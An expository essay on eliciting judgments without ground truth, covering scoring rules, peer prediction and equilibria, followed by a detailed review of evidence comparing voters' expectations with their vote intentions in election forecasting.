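# Asking what others expect: eliciting judgments when there is no ground truth

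## Judgments that cannot be checked, and three kinds of question

Information elicitation without verification is the study of how to get useful answers from people when nobody can compare them with the truth. It draws on economics, statistics and computer science. Most of its problems involve someone who wants to know something and a group of respondents who each know a little about it. For example, a journal editor asks referees whether a paper is sound, or a health ministry asks epidemiologists how many deaths a policy would prevent. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) add a newer case, platforms that collect people's comparisons of answers written by language models. The person asking would like to reward careful respondents and discount careless ones, but lacks the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the respondents'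 answers.

When answers cannot be checked, one family of methods asks people to predict either what will happen or what other people will answer. The asker then uses the predictions to correct the group's answer or to decide whom to pay. Much of the work on payment builds on two proposals from the early 2000s, one by the economist Drazen Prelec and one by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. There were more than 25 such schemes by the time Lehmann (2025) reviewed them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*.

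### Why an answer may be out of reach

Some questions will be answered eventually, but too late for today's forecasters to expect a prize for being right. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

Other questions are counterfactual, which means they concern what would have happened under a choice that nobody made. A government that orders people to wear masks during an epidemic learns how many people die with the order in force, but never how many would have died without it. Karger and colleagues explain that subtracting a forecast of deaths if the government issues the order from a forecast of deaths if it does not can misstate the order's effect. Governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is already severe, so a forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may still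 predict more deaths with the order. They propose asking forecasters to suppose that the order takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged. This isolates the effect of the order, but no later event can show whether the forecasters' answers are correct.

A third group of questions is subjective. Faltings (2023) observes in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* that hotel guests apply different criteria, so a hotel has no true rating. The asker can at most want an accurate picture of how opinions are distributed. Private facts raise a similar difficulty because only the person reporting them knows the truth. Lehmann's example is a drug trial in which patients must report whether they drank alcohol.

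Another obstacle is cost. Anyone can check whether "dog" is a fair label for a photograph, but *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) reports more than a hundred million labels for one online labelling game, too many to check one by one. Cost is the mildest of the four obstacles because checking a few answers is often enough. Suppose an editor wants to know which of ten published studies would hold up if repeated, but can afford to repeat only one. The editor can collect forecasts on all ten, then draw one study at random and pay for accuracy on that study alone. Lehmann points out that a small chance of a check lowers the expected reward without changing which answer earns the most. The editor can compensate by raising the prize. Cost is a good reason to forgo checking only when even a few checks would be too expensive.

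For some questions that look checkable, paying for accuracy does not encourage honest answers. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an admissions officer with a veto can always make her forecast come true by rejecting the candidate. Lehmann considers a manager who asks the staff how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The staff will be paid only if the firm survives, so they do best to answer zero whatever they think. The same problem affects any forecast of a catastrophe that would make the reward worthless.

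### Three questions

Take an election survey. The interviewer can ask three different things.

- **What do you think, or what do you intend?** "Whom will you vote for?" is an intention question. For a scientific claim, the counterpart is "Do you find this convincing?"
- **What will happen?** "Who do you think will win?" is an expectation question.
- **What will others answer?** "What percentage of the people taking this survey will say that they are voting for the incumbent?" The replies are predicted answers.

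A person's answers to different kinds of question can seem to conflict without being inconsistent. A voter may support a candidate she expects to lose. A referee may think a paper is wrong and still predict that most other referees will recommend it, perhaps because the flaw is hard to spot.

The second and third questions are separate even in an election, where they are easy to confuse because the outcome is itself something that other people do. The electorate is larger than the survey sample, and some of those who name a candidate will not vote. The difference is obvious for a question about deaths in the next century, because the outcome is decades away, while the other respondents' answers are available as soon as the survey closes. The third question always has a checkable answer, even when the subject of the survey does not, which is why so many of the methods rely on it. Prelec's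 method combines it with the first. In Lehmann's version for academic peer review, each referee states whether the journal should publish the paper and how likely other referees are to agree. Karger and colleagues use the third question alone, and have forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group.

The drawback is that someone can correctly predict other people's answers without being right about the world. For example, if everyone on a panel shares a mistake, a perfect prediction of the panel's answers will include that mistake.

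### Two jobs

Someone who consults a panel may want help with either of two jobs. One is aggregation, which means combining many answers into a single estimate that is better than a typical individual's. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses the standard example from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, in which around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock show. Their guesses varied a good deal, but the average was very close to the true weight.

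The other job is to give people a reason to be honest and careful. Miller and colleagues describe two obstacles. Forming an opinion takes time and benefits somebody else, so people do too little of it. They may also misreport their opinions out of kindness, fear of retaliation or a conflict of interest. The organisers of Galton's ox show addressed both obstacles by giving prizes for the best guesses, which they could identify because they weighed the ox.

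Getting people to answer honestly and carefully is a separate job from combining their answers, and success at one does not bring success at the other. Majority voting is a method of aggregation that is hard to beat. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) sets out the conditions for it to work on a yes-or-no question: each voter must be right more often than chance, and the voters' errors must not be highly correlated. If a panel of honest people have all read the same mistaken article, their errors are correlated and the majority is wrong. Paying them to be honest would change nothing, since they already are. Likewise, a formula that combines sincere answers very well gives a reviewer no reason to work carefully if the fee is the same for a glance as for a day's work.

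Researchers have tried to do both jobs at once. *Collective Revelation* proposes a scheme meant to make participants truthful and give more weight to the better informed, all without ground truth. It describes earlier methods as achieving only some of these aims. The aims also depend on the type of question. For a forecast about the next century, a better estimate is one closer to the eventual number. Hotel ratings have no such number, so it is unclear what it would mean to find the truth behind the majority's error, but it still makes sense to pay people for honest reports.

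### Signals, priors, scoring rules and equilibria

A respondent's signal is the private evidence or impression she bases her answer on, such as a diner's experience of one meal or a referee's sense that an argument holds. Signals are noisy, so two honest people can get different signals from the same paper.

The common prior is the assumption that all respondents start from the same beliefs about how signals and truth are related. Before reading anything, they agree on how often claims of this sort are true and on how often a true or a false claim persuades a reader. Any later disagreement comes from their signals. This is a strong assumption, and Lehmann cites published survey data in which respondents often start with very different beliefs. Waggoner and Chen prove that, even with a common prior, no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case. The designer must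 either know how the respondents' signals are related or limit the method to certain kinds of signal.

Scoring rules were designed for the easier case, in which the outcome becomes known. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best score, on average, for reporting the probability she believes. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with being the first to look, in a 1950 paper, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

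Paying forecasters according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, and her employer pays her one dollar multiplied by the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she reports 70%, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 cents on average. If she reports that rain is certain, she earns 70 cents on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note the intuitive appeal of this linear score and show that it is not proper.

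Two rules that are proper recur throughout the subject. The Brier score is a penalty, (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is a reward, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and a value nearer zero is better. Here is what the same forecaster can expect if she tells the truth, and if she exaggerates her 70% to 90%:

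- Brier penalty: honest, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21; exaggerated, 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.
- Logarithmic reward: honest, 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61; exaggerated, 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. With the Brier score, a misreport raises the expected penalty by the square of the distance between the report and the belief, here 0.2² = 0.04, so a small exaggeration adds little and a large one adds a lot. The logarithmic score is harsher at the extremes, where a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives a score of minus infinity. Some authors write these rules as rewards and others as penalties, which changes only the sign. Honest reporting is optimal for a forecaster who wants to maximize her average payment, but one who dislikes risk may still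 have a reason to shade her report.

Both formulas need the outcome y, which Faltings notes is impossible or too costly to obtain in most cases of interest. In peer prediction, Miller and colleagues replace the missing outcome with another person's report.

Because that substitution makes a respondent's pay depend on other people's reports, she has to consider what they will do. If the outcome were known, she would do best to report honestly whatever anyone else did. Without it, the result to look for is an equilibrium, which is a set of reports such that no respondent can earn more by changing only her own. In a truthful equilibrium, nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

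A game can have several equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three do the modelling, none gains by switching, but the same is true if all three write 0. The second case is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives an agreed or default answer. So a proof that honesty is an equilibrium does not show that respondents will settle on it.

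### The reviewer example

In the following case, reviewers judge whether a claim is true. It has the same structure as an example in Miller and colleagues, where raters form good or bad impressions of a product that is itself good or bad. Each reviewer reads the claim alone and finds it either convincing or not, and that impression is the reviewer's signal. A true claim convinces 90% of reviewers and a false one convinces 60%, so even the false claims sound plausible to most reviewers. Half of the claims are true. The reviewers know all of these figures, which make up their common prior. Given whether a claim is true, one reviewer's impression gives no further information about another's.

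Consider a reviewer who reads 200 claims, 100 of them true and 100 false. She finds 90 of the true ones convincing and 60 of the false ones, 150 in all. Of those 150, 90 are true, which is 60%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for a single claim:

P(true, given convinced) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

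From this she can work out what to expect of her colleagues. There is a 60% chance that the claim is true, in which case 90% of them will find it convincing, and a 40% chance that it is false, in which case 60% will:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

So a convinced reviewer gives the claim a 60% chance of being true and expects 78% of the others to be convinced.

The remaining 50 claims leave her unconvinced. Ten of them are true and 40 are false:

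P(true, given unconvinced) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

Her forecast of the others falls as well, though by less:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

An unconvinced reviewer gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, and still expects 66% of the others to find it convincing.

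## Who will win, or whom will you vote for: the election record

Elections make it easy to compare the intention question with the expectation question, because the outcome becomes known on a set date. Pollsters nearly always ask about intentions and only sometimes about expectations, and the press treats the leader in the intention polls as the likely winner. Political scientists call a forecast based on expectations a citizen forecast, and several argue that it is more accurate than one based on intentions.

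### The same respondents, both questions

Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions using the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys. About a month before each presidential election, interviewers asked people whom they would vote for and who they thought would be elected. They kept only the respondents who named a major-party candidate in answer to both questions, so the two forecasts came from the same people and any difference in accuracy had to come from the questions.

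Nationally, the two questions were almost equally accurate. In the 15 presidential elections from 1952 to 2008, a majority of respondents expected the eventual winner to win 12 times and intended to vote for him 11 times. The majority answers differed only in 2004, when slightly more than half of respondents planned to vote for John Kerry but 68% expected George W. Bush to win.

One disagreement in 56 years is little evidence, so Rothschild and Wolfers also looked at state races. In ten of those election years, interviewers had asked which candidate would carry the respondent's own state, which gave 345 races and 13,208 respondents. The candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 279 races (80.9%), while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 239 (69.3%). In the 76 races where these were different candidates, the one expected to win did so in 58, about three quarters. Expectations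 were more accurate than intentions in eight of the ten years, equally accurate in 2008 and slightly less accurate in 1972.

To forecast a candidate's share of the vote, Rothschild and Wolfers estimated a curve that converts the share of people who expect the candidate to win into a vote share. On that curve, a candidate whom two thirds of people expect to win gets about 56% of the vote. They also moved every forecast towards the historical average, with the largest adjustments for the smallest samples, because a lopsided answer from a handful of people is mostly chance.

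In the 311 races before 2008, the corrected forecasts had a root mean squared error of 6.0 percentage points when based on expectations and 7.6 when based on intentions. This measure gives the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on large ones. The best weighted average of the two forecasts for these races put about 90% of the weight on expectations.

However, the average sample was only 38 people per state, which favours the expectation question. Suppose a candidate is about to win a state with 54% of the vote. A random sample of 38 voters will contain a majority for that candidate only about 69% of the time. According to Rothschild and Wolfers's curve, about 60% of people in the state will expect the candidate to win. Because this majority is larger, a sample of 38 will show it about 91% of the time. With 1,000 respondents, sampling error is so small that either question will give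 the right winner at least 99% of the time.

In interviews after the election, the candidate most respondents said they had voted for won the state in only 70.4% of races, hardly better than the 69.3% for intentions. This also suggests that the intention question failed mainly because of sampling error, and much less because people changed their minds. Expectations predicted the winner more often than even an honest report of how the people in the sample voted.

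Rothschild and Wolfers set aside the 2008 election to test formulas they had estimated on earlier years. Across 34 states, the errors were 8.5 points for expectations and 9.4 for intentions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Forecasts from the two questions got the winner right in the same proportion of states.

### Larger polls and other countries

A pollster with an ordinary budget interviews far more than 38 people, so Rothschild and Wolfers searched archives for any poll, in any country, that included both questions. Most had around 1,000 respondents. The table gives the share of polls in which the answers to each question correctly predicted the winner, with Australia listed separately.

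| When and where | Expectation right | Intention right | Number of polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 90 days, United States | 84.9% | 81.3% | 252 |
| Last 90 days, Australia | 88.9% | 41.7% | 36 |
| Last 90 days, other countries | 72% | 72% | 50 |
| 91 to 180 days, all countries | 73.6% | 56.0% | 91 |
| Over 180 days, Australia | 24.4% | 66.3% | 86 |
| Over 180 days, all other countries | 65% | 61% | 119 |

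In the last 90 days of American campaigns, asking people who will win predicted the winner in only nine more polls out of 252 than asking whom they will vote for. Outside the United States, the expectation question was correct in 79.1% of polls and the voting question in 59.3%, but the entire difference comes from 36 Australian polls about three elections. In the other countries, each question was correct in 36 of 50 polls.

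More than 180 days before the vote, expectations were correct 47.8% of the time, against 62.9% for intentions. Rothschild and Wolfers were not sure why, though they noted that many of these polls took place a year or more ahead. The gap again comes from Australia, whose 86 early polls cover just two elections. Without them, expectations have a slight lead. The collection gives reasonable support for asking about expectations three to six months before an election, but little evidence about how they would perform in a large poll in the final weeks.

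In *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck gathered a longer series from Britain, with 449 months of polls from 1950 to 2017 that included both questions. Their model predicts a party's share of seats in Parliament from its share at the previous election and the percentages of people who expect each main party to win. A second model is identical except that it uses intentions instead of expectations. They estimated both models on elections up to 1983 to forecast 1987, then added each election to the data before forecasting the next, through 2017.

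Over those eight test elections, the expectation model correctly predicted the largest party in 80% of months, compared with 73% for the intention model. Its average error in seat share was 3.9 points, compared with 4.9. The expectation model's lead in predicting the largest party depends heavily on one election. Before the 2015 vote, it predicted a Conservative win in all 46 months, while the intention model did so in only 17. Before Labour's landslide in 1997, the expectation model was right in 5 of 34 months and the intention model in 21. In each of the other six elections, the number of months in which the two models were right differed by at most one.

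Murr and colleagues also compare expectations with several other intention models, and there expectations are right 100% of the time. However, the comparison leaves out 1997, 2005 and 2010, because the other models work only when constituency boundaries stay the same between elections. The expectation model predicted the wrong party in only two elections, 1997 and 2010, and both are among those left out.

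### Against markets, experts and models

In *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*, Graefe compared citizen forecasts with intention polls, prediction markets (where people bet on the result), experts and statistical models over the last 100 days of the seven American presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Citizen forecasts were the most accurate on average, both for the winner and for the share of the vote. Their vote-share error was 51% lower than that of polls published on the same day. Graefe also found that the majority named the right winner in 193 (89%) of 217 expectation surveys between 1932 and 2012.

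The 2012 campaign shows that citizen forecasts have an advantage over polls because they vary less. Barack Obama won by about four points. Graefe's *Asking voters who they think will win...* (2014) reports that individual intention polls in the last 100 days ranged from a three-point lead for Mitt Romney to an 18-point lead for Obama. Citizen forecasts stayed between one and six points for Obama.

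Some of this steadiness comes from the formula that turns expectations into votes. PollyVote, a forecasting project that Graefe helps to run, gives an updated version in *US 2024 -> Expectations*:

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

V is the percentage of the two-party vote that goes to the party holding the presidency, and E is the proportion of respondents who expect that party to win, from 0 to 1. If E rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the forecast rises by only 1.6 points. The forecast always falls between 41.4% and 57.3%, whereas a raw intention poll has no such limits. Before Rothschild and Wolfers made the extreme forecasts less extreme, the typical miss was 15.1 points for intentions and 8.9 for expectations. After they corrected both, the gap fell from 6.2 points to 1.6, which suggests that the limited range explains much of the original difference.

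Citizen forecasts had a much smaller lead over prediction markets. Graefe (2015), in *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys...*, puts it at 6%, or less than a tenth of a percentage point when typical errors are a little over one point. Over the last 90 days of six elections, citizen forecasts missed by 1.32 points, while an average of the other four methods missed by 1.16. Adding citizen forecasts to that average cut its error to 1.08, so they contained some information that the other methods lacked.

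### 2016, 2020 and 2024

Most of this evidence comes from studies of elections whose results were already known. Publishing a forecast before the vote is a harder test, and citizen forecasts have done badly on it in the last three presidential elections.

A few days before the 2016 election, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck (2016), in *Using citizen forecasts we predict...*, reported on 595 Americans whom they had recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of those who named one of the two main candidates, 74.8% expected Clinton to win. A curve estimated from past elections turned this into 54.4% of the two-party vote. A second formula turned votes into seats in the Electoral College, the state-by-state body that chooses the president:

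Electoral vote percentage = −198 + 4.88 × popular vote percentage

This gave Clinton about 67% of the electoral votes, or 362 of 538. She won 51.1% of the two-party vote but lost the Electoral College to Donald Trump by 304 votes to 227.

The forecast of Clinton's share of the popular vote was 3.3 points too high. An average of ordinary polls, which Murr and colleagues quoted for contrast, gave her 51.4% after they removed undecided voters, only 0.3 points above her true share of 51.1%. The second formula then magnified the forecast's error by adding about 26 electoral votes for every extra point of the popular vote. Even with Clinton's true share, it would have predicted a narrow victory with 276 electoral votes, but she lost.

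Yet *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) found that citizen forecasts were the most accurate of six methods. Over the last 100 days, they missed the popular vote by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for poll averages. Both assessments are correct. Most respondents wrongly expected Clinton to become president, but a formula converted their answers into a good estimate of the national vote, which she did win.

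Asking people about their own states ought to avoid this problem. Murr and Lewis-Beck, in *Citizen Forecasting 2020*, did so in July 2020 with 2,483 Mechanical Turk respondents, and gave each state to the candidate whom most respondents there expected to carry it. This method forecast a comfortable win for Trump, and a larger one when they used a formula based on past state results. Some state forecasts were very odd. Only 25 of 60 Californians expected Joe Biden to carry California, which he won easily. Murr and Lewis-Beck rechecked their calculations, found no mistake and published the figures. *Asking people in each state who they think will win...* (2020) reports that they repeated the survey in October with 2,352 new respondents and got nearly the same forecast, but Biden won the election.

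In 2024 the political scientists Leiter and Lewis-Beck ran a series of citizen forecasts for Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election newsletter at the University of Virginia. In the last survey, in late September, 55% expected Kamala Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to win. A majority also expected Harris to win when asked specifically about the Electoral College. In the Ohio Capital Journal article *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for...*, Jackson (2024) quoted the forecasters' claim that since 1956 every candidate whom more than half of respondents expected to win had won. But Rothschild and Wolfers's figures show that, among people who named a major-party candidate, majorities expected the loser to win in 1960, 1980 and 2000.

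In autumn 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Springfield asked 2,000 Americans to predict the electoral vote. NPR Illinois' *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for...* (2024) gives three versions of the forecast, all with Harris ahead. Half of the respondents first saw a reminder of the 2020 result, and their median prediction for Harris was 20 electoral votes higher than the other half's. The version that counted state majorities gave her the largest lead, including a win in Arkansas, one of the safest Republican states.

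| Citizen forecast | Predicted electoral votes (Democrat–Republican) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, national question | 362–176 | 227–304 |
| 2020, July, state majorities | 204–334 | 306–232 |
| 2020, July, formula | 181–357 | 306–232 |
| 2020, October, state majorities | 218–320 | 306–232 |
| 2024, median without reminder | 272–266 | 226–312 |
| 2024, median with reminder | 292–246 | 226–312 |
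| 2024, state majorities | 305–233 | 226–312 |

All seven forecasts in the table predicted the wrong winner. Competing forecasts were also wrong in 2024. The seven professional forecasts listed by NPR Illinois predicted between 273 and 287 electoral votes for Harris, and *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) combined forecasts to predict 276. In 2020, by contrast, ordinary polls showed Biden ahead throughout.

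The method again looks better when judged by the popular vote in 2024. Harris received 49.19% of the two-party vote, according to ECU's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. PollyVote's formula, applied to Leiter and Lewis-Beck's last survey, gives her 50.4%, which is 1.2 points too high. Citizen forecasts missed by the same amount on average between 1992 and 2012, but most of those elections were not so close. When the vote is within a point of a tie, an error of that size is enough to predict the wrong winner.

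### Expecting the party in power to win

In *Assessing 2020's political science forecasts*, written for Sabato's Crystal Ball, Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist with his own forecasting model, offered an explanation for the 2020 failure. He argued that voters generally expect a sitting president to be re-elected, even when many of them plan to vote against him.

The other failures fit this account, at least if it applies to presidents' parties as well as to presidents. In 1960, 1980, 2000, 2016 and 2024, most respondents wrongly expected the party in the White House to keep it. The British model's worst result came in 1997, when the Conservatives lost power after 18 years. But majorities correctly foresaw changes of party in 1952, 1968, 1976, 1992 and 2008.

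A formula can allow for some of this tendency. PollyVote's formula predicts a win for the party in power only if at least 54% of respondents expect one. In July 2020, 51.3% of Murr and Lewis-Beck's respondents expected Biden to become president. Their own national formula, which does not distinguish incumbents from challengers, predicted that Biden would narrowly lose with 49.6% of the vote. PollyVote's formula predicts a narrow win with 50.9% from the same answers. Biden received about 52.2%. PollyVote has an advantage in this comparison because Graefe's project had updated its formula with the 2020 result, but the comparison still shows that the choice of formula can decide which candidate a citizen forecast favours.

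### How few elections there are

The 345 state races in Rothschild and Wolfers's main test come from only ten presidential elections. Races in the same year are not independent, because a late national swing moves many states together. Rothschild and Wolfers allowed for this in their statistics, and expectations' lead of 11.6 percentage points was still well beyond what chance would explain, so the finding for small samples is fairly secure.

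Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that asking who will win beats a good national poll. Graefe's comparison with other methods covers seven elections, his 217 surveys cover at most 21, and the British test covers eight. In the American National Election Studies, answers to the two national questions pointed to different winners once. Leaving out 2020, when respondents were almost evenly split, answers to the expectation question have correctly predicted the next president in 13 of 18 elections since 1952, if 2012 counts as a success and 2016 and 2024 as failures.

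The evidence for a tilt towards the party in power comes from even fewer failures. If each of the five national misses had been equally likely to favour either side, all five would have leaned the same way about one time in sixteen.

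## Why voters' expectations carry more information than their intentions

A voter who says whom she will vote for reports one vote. When she says who will win, she can also draw on what she knows about her friends, family and coworkers. Rothschild and Wolfers built a model around this idea and used their state races to estimate how much voters know.

### An informal poll of eleven people

Suppose each respondent knows how m people, herself included, plan to vote, and expects the candidate leading among them to win. Let v be the Democrat's share of the two-party vote. If those m people are a random sample of voters, the Democrat's share among them has mean v and variance v(1 − v)/m. In a close race v(1 − v) is about ¼, so the standard deviation, or typical sampling error, is about 1/(2√m).

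The respondent expects the Democrat to win if more than half of her informal poll supports the Democrat. How often that happens depends on the distance between v and one half, measured in standard deviations:

(v − ½) ÷ 1/(2√m) = √m(2v − 1)

If the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, the share of respondents who expect the Democrat to win is

Φ(√m(2v − 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

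A respondent with an m of 1 knows only her own vote, so asking her who will win adds nothing. As m grows, a small lead among voters produces a large majority who expect the leader to win. Rothschild and Wolfers fitted the formula to 11,548 answers from 311 state races and got an m of about 11. The curve that converts expectations into vote shares is the inverse of this formula.

An m of 11 means that a typical respondent's impression of the Democrat's share is off by about 15 percentage points. A voter who never discusses politics could have the same m from reading a fairly informative local newspaper.

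### Where the twenty friends come from

According to the paper's abstract, voters respond as if they had polled twenty friends. The estimate would be smaller if it did not allow for friends' tendency to vote alike.

A lean in a voter's circle does little harm if she knows about it. If her friends usually vote 70% Democratic and only 60% do so this year, she can tell that the Democrat is in trouble. The harm comes from shifts she cannot detect, because they make her friends' votes partly repeat one another. Rothschild and Wolfers write the value of such an informal poll as m(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the variation between informal polls that comes from these undetected shifts. The election data determine only the product, which is 11.

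To estimate ρ, they used a 2000 survey in which people named up to four others they discussed politics with and said how each had voted. Slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to a circle. Dividing 11 by the remaining share, slightly more than half, gives 20.

This last step, which produces the figure of twenty, is doubtful because it mixes up two kinds of correlation. In the formula, ρ describes the results of whole informal polls, but the survey measures how closely individual votes agree. When individual votes have a correlation of ρ, a poll of m friends is as informative as a poll of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.45, twenty friends are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no number of friends is equivalent to more than 2.2. Voters could not have been as well informed as they were unless they corrected for most of their friends' leanings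 or learned from other sources. The figure of eleven is unaffected because it comes straight from the election data.

Under the assumptions of *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022), a respondent's twenty friends carry only as much information as eleven strangers, so the paper overstates the result by equating one expectation with twenty intentions. The true figure is below eleven, because the respondent reports only who leads among her friends, not by how much. In a close race, her answer is worth about seven intentions.

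### A worked example

If a Democrat is about to win 55% of the vote and m is 11, the share of people who expect the Democrat to win is Φ(√11 × 0.10) = Φ(0.33), or 63%.

In a poll of 100 people, intentions will point to the wrong winner about 16% of the time, and expectations only about 0.4% of the time. The second figure assumes that the 100 informal polls are independent, so that one respondent's error doesn't help predict another's.

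Respondents' expectations are not fully independent, since respondents see the same news. Rothschild and Wolfers measured the overlap by how much people disagreed. If everyone in a state relied on one newspaper, they would all name the same candidate, whereas if they relied only on their own friends, they would split fairly evenly in close races. The answers were much nearer to the second pattern, and Rothschild and Wolfers used a model to estimate that shared information accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in people's impressions.

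That sounds small, but a larger sample will not remove it. The table gives the chance that a poll points to the wrong winner when the true result is 55–45.

| People polled | Intentions | Expectations, errors independent | Expectations, 14% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 27% | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically 0% | 19% |

When respondents' expectations share errors, they are still more accurate than intentions in a sample of 38, the average size in the state data, but less accurate in a sample of 100. The figures for intentions are too optimistic, however, because they assume a perfectly random sample of people who never change their minds. Real intention polls also have errors that a larger sample doesn't remove, especially when one side's supporters are less willing to take part.

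### Forecasting from one party's supporters

A sample of only Democrats is useless for an ordinary intention poll, but their expectations may still be useful for forecasting if they know something about how other people will vote. Rothschild and Wolfers tested this by discarding everyone who planned to vote Republican, then repeated the test with only the Republicans.

They first corrected for each side's optimism. The share of Democrats who expected a Democratic win was about 20 points higher than the model implied for the whole electorate, and the share of Republicans who did was about 11 points lower. After the correction, forecasts from Democrats' expectations had a root mean squared error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the full sample's intentions. For Republicans' expectations, the error was 6.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the full sample's intentions. The one-party samples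 averaged 19 people per state, half as many as the full samples.

The Democrats' advantage was only weakly significant. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated each party's optimism from the same elections they forecast. A pollster would have to estimate the correction from past elections and assume that supporters were as optimistic as usual.

### Wishful thinking or reasonable inference?

In the state data, 68.8% of people who planned to vote Democratic expected the Democrat to carry their state, and 73.0% of people who planned to vote Republican expected the Republican to. Psychologists have usually called this wishful thinking. Rothschild and Wolfers trace the finding to Samuel Hayes's study of the 1932 election, in which most of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected him to win, though he lost heavily. They also quote a 2011 paper by Krizan, Miller and Johar, who considered people's tendency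 to expect the outcome they prefer to be among the best-established results in their field.

Their own explanation for why a voter tends to expect her candidate to win doesn't require wishful thinking. A voter counts her own vote in her informal poll of friends. If she has ten friends and the race is tied, she will expect her candidate to win whenever at least five of them agree with her, which happens 62% of the time. If she has no other information, she is right to treat her own vote as evidence of how people vote.

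This explains only part of the pattern. The simple model predicts a correlation of 0.25 between intention and expectation in a close race, but the actual correlation is 0.42. Adding shared news and like-minded friends to the model lowers the prediction to 0.15. Rothschild and Wolfers say the full model explains about half of the gap between the two parties' expectations. In a tied race, though, it predicts a gap of 15 points, compared with 42 in the data.

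Some of the remainder could come from voters who fail to correct for their friends' leanings, which is a mistake but not wishful thinking. Some people may also come to prefer whichever candidate they think will win. A survey that asks people only once how they will vote and who they expect to win cannot separate these possibilities.

An experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij gives more direct evidence of the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. In March 2019, Americans on a survey website said whether Donald Trump should get a second term, then estimated what percentage of 300 other users would say yes. Those in favour estimated 52% on average, and those against estimated 34%. A second group first read a short warning that people tend to project their own opinions onto others. In that group the averages were 35% and 36%, and the correlation between opinion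 and estimate fell from 0.44 to −0.03.

If two people each count themselves as one voter among eleven, their estimates should differ by only nine points, half the gap in the first group. Like-minded friends might account for the rest. But the warning gave no information about Trump's popularity, so it should not have changed the estimates of people who were already making the best use of what they knew. The experiment was small, with about 115 people in each group, and almost all the difference was among Trump's supporters, who may have overcorrected. It also tested estimates about strangers, not forecasts of who would win.

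For a pollster, projection mostly wastes information. A respondent who assumes that everyone agrees with her has an m of 1, so her expectation only repeats her intention.

### Asking about friends directly

If voters' knowledge comes from the people around them, a pollster can use social-circle questions to ask about those people. In their American polls, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018, *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*) asked respondents to think of all the adults they had been in touch with during the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these contacts would vote, and then how those votes would divide between the candidates. The answers give a vote share without a conversion curve, and they rely more on direct experience than on guesses about the whole country.

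Galesic and colleagues asked the question in two national samples before the 2016 American election and one before the 2017 French election. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) covers the Netherlands and Sweden, where respondents divided their contacts among as many as 13 named parties. *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), from CSH, the Vienna research institute where Galesic now works, adds a survey from Austria. The table gives the average error in percentage points across candidates or parties, including "other".

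| Election and poll | Intention question | Social-circle question |
|---|---|---|
| United States 2016, GfK | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| United States 2016, USC | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sweden 2018 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Austria 2024 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

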